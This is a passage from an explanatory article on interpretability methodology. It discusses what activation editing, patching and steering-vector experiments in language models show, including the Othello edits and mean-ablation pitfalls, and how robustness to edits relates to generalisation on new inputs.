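For the first kind, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to follow a series of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at one written state so that it represented the opposite bit, without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after similar edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer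 changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only favoured one answer.

To test steering, the researchers used prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. In a shuffled version, they paired the words with the wrong translations. They then tried to restore the right answer by editing the activation at the shuffled prompt's last position. The table shows how much each edit raised the probability of the right answer, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no improvement. A value of 1 is the gain from copying the last position's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones, which reproduces the correct prompt's output.

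| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The full steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer, so steering did not work by recreating the activation the model has when it does the task normally.

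In Llama, no other direction of the same length had an effect above 0.09. In Qwen, three other directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, larger than that of the intended vector. Two of them pointed from the shuffled prompt towards the correct one, so their effect is not surprising. The third was a steering vector for a different task.

The copied activation may have failed because later layers still had access to the shuffled examples at earlier positions. The normal computation may also depend on several positions or layers together. Shih and colleagues examined only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They show that successful steering can differ greatly from the normal computation, but they do not show how often this happens.

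### How much the evidence from patching still shows

The Othello experiment holds up fairly well against these objections. Editing the colour of a disc may well have taken the network's activations outside their normal range, but an accidental effect would probably not follow the rules of the game across many edited boards. As in the puzzle with the edited bit, the network applied a known rule to the new value.

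A patch that only makes one answer more or less likely is weaker evidence, because an artefact could do the same. Replacing a part's activation with its average can also mislead. If the part represents numbers as points on a circle, the average is the centre, which represents no number. A large drop in accuracy could then mean that the network depends on the missing information, or only that it cannot process an activation at the centre. This is not a serious problem for the arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues isolated, because the circuit kept nearly all of its performance when they replaced everything outside it with averages.

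Researchers can strengthen evidence from activation edits by checking that an edit still works at its natural size and that equally large edits in other directions do not have the same effect. The most convincing check is to change a later step of the problem and see whether the answer changes as the proposed method predicts.

### Robustness to edits and robustness to new inputs

A network that fails when someone edits its activations may still do well on new inputs. An edit can put any vector into a layer, but an input can produce only the vectors that the earlier layers compute from it. Unfamiliar images usually made late activations smaller, whereas strong steering, which edits activations, normally makes them larger.

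A network that tolerates edits to its activations does not necessarily generalize well either. If a network classifies birds by their background, a waterbird on land may produce activations that are normal for a land scene. The network gives the wrong answer because its rule is wrong, even though it could tolerate large edits in many directions.

Editing activations helps explain how a model handles new inputs only if the edits imitate what those inputs do to the activations. If a classifier does worse on X-rays from a new hospital, researchers could measure how its activations on those X-rays differ from its activations on familiar ones, then make the same change to the activations from familiar X-rays. If the classifier then made similar mistakes, the change in activations would probably be a cause of its errors at the new hospital. If it didn't, the new X-rays might be harder to diagnose,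 or the edit might have missed the difference that causes the errors.
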